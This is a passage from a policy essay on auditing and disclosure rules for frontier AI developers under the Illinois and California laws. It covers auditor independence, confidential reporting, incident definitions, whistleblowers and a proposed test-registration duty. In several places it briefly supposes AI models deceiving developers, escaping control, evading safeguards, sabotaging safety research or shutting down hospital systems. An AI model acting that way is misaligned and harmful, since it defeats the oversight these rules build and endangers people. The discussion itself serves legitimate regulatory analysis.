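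Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first is roughly today's best practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second involves more access and less reliance on the company's word, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Readers may therefore trust the first Illinois audits, due in 2028, more than they should. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its level of assurance, which the law could require at almost no cost.

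Audits also go out of date. Illinois requires only one a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

The results from Gujarat suggest that developers should not choose and pay their own auditors, which Illinois allows them to do. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public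 companies.

The Illinois General Assembly has already authorised the state to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. It could amend the act so that the charge also covers audit fees and officials appoint the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would achieve less with so few developers than it did with hundreds of factories, but paying auditors through the state would still remove their main reason to please the companies they audit.

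Finding enough auditors and agreeing on their methods will be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says there are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and no established system of certified assessors. It suggests that government assessors could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier labs. The argument about independence is strong, but New York City's reviewers were also independent, and they missed most of the potential problems in bias audits. A government assessor would also need to hire specialists and give them enough time.

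Those specialists are scarce. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but they show the difficulty with waiting periods, which would protect auditors' independence but shrink the pool of candidates further. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from mandatory audits.

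California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, although StateScoop calls the two laws "new audit requirements". The law does give developers a modest reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard.

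California has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors, so Illinois's first auditors may start work before California has decided who qualifies. The registry does not have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

A newer California proposal, the Assure Act, would go further by placing third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor who was always present could keep up with changes better than one who came once a year, but might grow too close to the people being audited.

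Not all developers oppose audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt much of the states' approach and override their laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal methods and assessors exist, leaving a period when neither system works.

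### Full details for the regulator, a summary for the public

Developers might be more precise if a law required them to file a full document confidentially with officials and publish only a summary. Precision would then carry less risk for them, because competitors, attackers and potential plaintiffs would see only the summary. Charnock and colleagues favour an arrangement like this for internal models. Brundage and colleagues favour one for audit reports, but would send regulators the full version only in some cases.

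Details of safeguards are the best candidates for confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues point out that these details could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, evade the safeguards. But the regulator would have to protect what it received, because an office holding descriptions of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers.

Illinois should require developers to give the state their full audit reports. Under its law, a developer has to submit only a redacted version, even if the state asks for more, so it can withhold the same passages from officials as from the public. With the full report, the state could judge whether the redactions were justified.

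Confidential information is also useless if it stays with people who can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of reports on internal use, even though those reports may be the most relevant to national security. State agencies often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national security risks, so Arnold and Llerena want them to be able to pass the information to those who can.

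Under this system, the public would lose the help of most outsiders who could analyse an incident, because they would never see the confidential report. Within days of the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts, academics and employees of rival developers began to analyse the facts and ask questions, and Arnold and Llerena consider this help invaluable.

A good rule would therefore keep as much as possible in the public version. It may be enough to separate a fact from the detail that makes it sensitive, as with the chemicals used in fracking. A developer could publish how often testers defeated a safeguard and file the method confidentially. An official who had read both versions could certify that the public one was fair. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before publishing information that becomes less sensitive with time, such as how an internal model is related to a public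 one.

### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when it causes no harm. They would also consider events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Developers would have to report a model's deception, but an incident would no longer have to involve deception to require a report. The Hugging Face attack would easily qualify for reporting.

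To limit the burden, they suggest that a developer dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a fuller report later. Officials would then need the power to ask questions, such as how the developer detected the problem, how long that took, whether anything similar had happened before, and how hard it was for the model to escape. Nobody can anticipate every important question when writing a form, so this power would probably add more information than extra boxes on the form would.

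The word "unexpected" in these criteria is vague, and a developer that expected its models to misbehave could argue that none of their misbehavior was reportable. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to refine the definition as people learn which events matter. However, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. It would be safer for legislators to put a usable definition in the law and let the agency revise it.

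OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, the company called for the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring would look for conduct that "could" get past another organisation's defences and expose its private data, according to The Next Web.

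Mandatory monitoring would be an improvement, because a developer can't report an incident it never noticed. The word "could" also suggests that near misses would count. But OpenAI's definition closely fits what had just happened at Hugging Face, and the next serious incident may look different. The definition wouldn't cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, because no third party was involved. On a plain reading, it also wouldn't cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information.

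Some people suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and argues that the requirements could create a "moat" around established developers. The costs are not trivial, since OpenAI says its own new protections have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also says it has already introduced universal monitoring for its Astra model, so the law would make rivals pay for monitoring that OpenAI has largely paid for already.

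Kimura adds that the protections may still be necessary. The suspicion is a good reason to be careful about which companies the duty covers. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that start-ups often can't absorb compliance costs. Limiting the duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would spare them, but it would also exempt a small company whose experiments were just as dangerous. A company that can afford to train a model above the computing threshold can probably afford some monitoring, so a lighter duty for smaller frontier developers seems reasonable.

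### Protecting employees who report false statements

If a developer publishes a false test result, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover some of them, but Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

The Illinois act also defines covered employees narrowly, as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". An editor who works on the model card, or a data engineer who notices that the company left out a bad test run, might not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law may still protect them, but they would have no right to use the act's anonymous reporting channel, which gives covered employees monthly updates on the company's investigation.

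Legislators could instead protect anyone who learns through their work that a required disclosure is false or incomplete, including contractors and outside testers. Covered employees in both states can already report violations of the law, including materially false statements. But a vague statement is hard to prove false. An employee who thinks the company's "extensive" testing was poor has only an opinion. If the company had to publish the number of trials and wrote 40, an employee who knew it ran 12 would have evidence.

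Wider protection would bring some mistaken or malicious complaints, and staff might be less frank with each other if they feared that a colleague would report them. It need not expose trade secrets, because the law can limit protection to reports made inside the company or to the authorities. If only four people saw a result, the company may guess who reported it, even if the report was anonymous. There is little evidence yet on how often AI employees would use this protection, so the argument for it rests mostly on the fact that they are likely to know the truth.

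### One vague duty, rewritten

The Illinois act, like California's law, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" several topics, including "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". A developer could comply by writing that "senior leaders carefully review all relevant assessments before deployment". To show that the statement was false, someone would have to prove that no careful review took place.

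The duty could instead read:

Disclosures would be more informative if the law required large frontier developers to register each test with the responsible agency before testing a frontier model for a catastrophic risk. The registration would state the model version, the number of trials, the time and computing power allowed for each trial, the result that would lead the developer to delay or restrict the model, and what the developer would then do. Developers would have to register at least one test for each kind of catastrophic risk defined in the law, and write "none" if no result would lead them to delay or restrict the model. Before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company, they would have to publish these facts for every registered test, along with the result, any departure from the plan, the name of any outside organisation that ran or repeated the test, and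 the title of the person who approved the decision. They could withhold test questions, prompts and methods of attack from the public, but would have to file them with the agency.

Different people could check different parts of this disclosure:

| Published fact | Who could show that it was false |
|---|---|
| The result that would have stopped or restricted the model | Any official with the dated registration |
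| Number of trials, time and computing power | An auditor with access to the computer logs, or an employee |
| The test result | An outside tester with access to the same model version |
| Who ran or repeated the test | The organisation named |
| Who approved the decision | An auditor or employee with access to internal records |

Officials would need little expertise to check the most important fact, because they would only have to compare the published limit with the one on file. The register would also show when results were missing, as the clinical trials register does.

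The rewritten duty leaves developers free to choose their tests and use their judgement. Anthropic based its decision about the biological risks of Mythos 5.1 mainly on experts' opinions, so it might have had to write "none" for its RNA test. That would be a legitimate answer, but readers would see that no score on the test would have changed the decision. Readers would also notice if one developer wrote "none" for every test and its competitors did not.

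A developer could still set a limit so high that no model would reach it. This would be legal, but the limit would be public, and critics could object to it before the next model came out. More seriously, a developer could run many tests privately and register only the ones its model was likely to pass. Requiring it to register every experiment would prevent this, but would discourage the exploratory research that finds new dangers. It would be better to let an auditor see the logs of unregistered tests.
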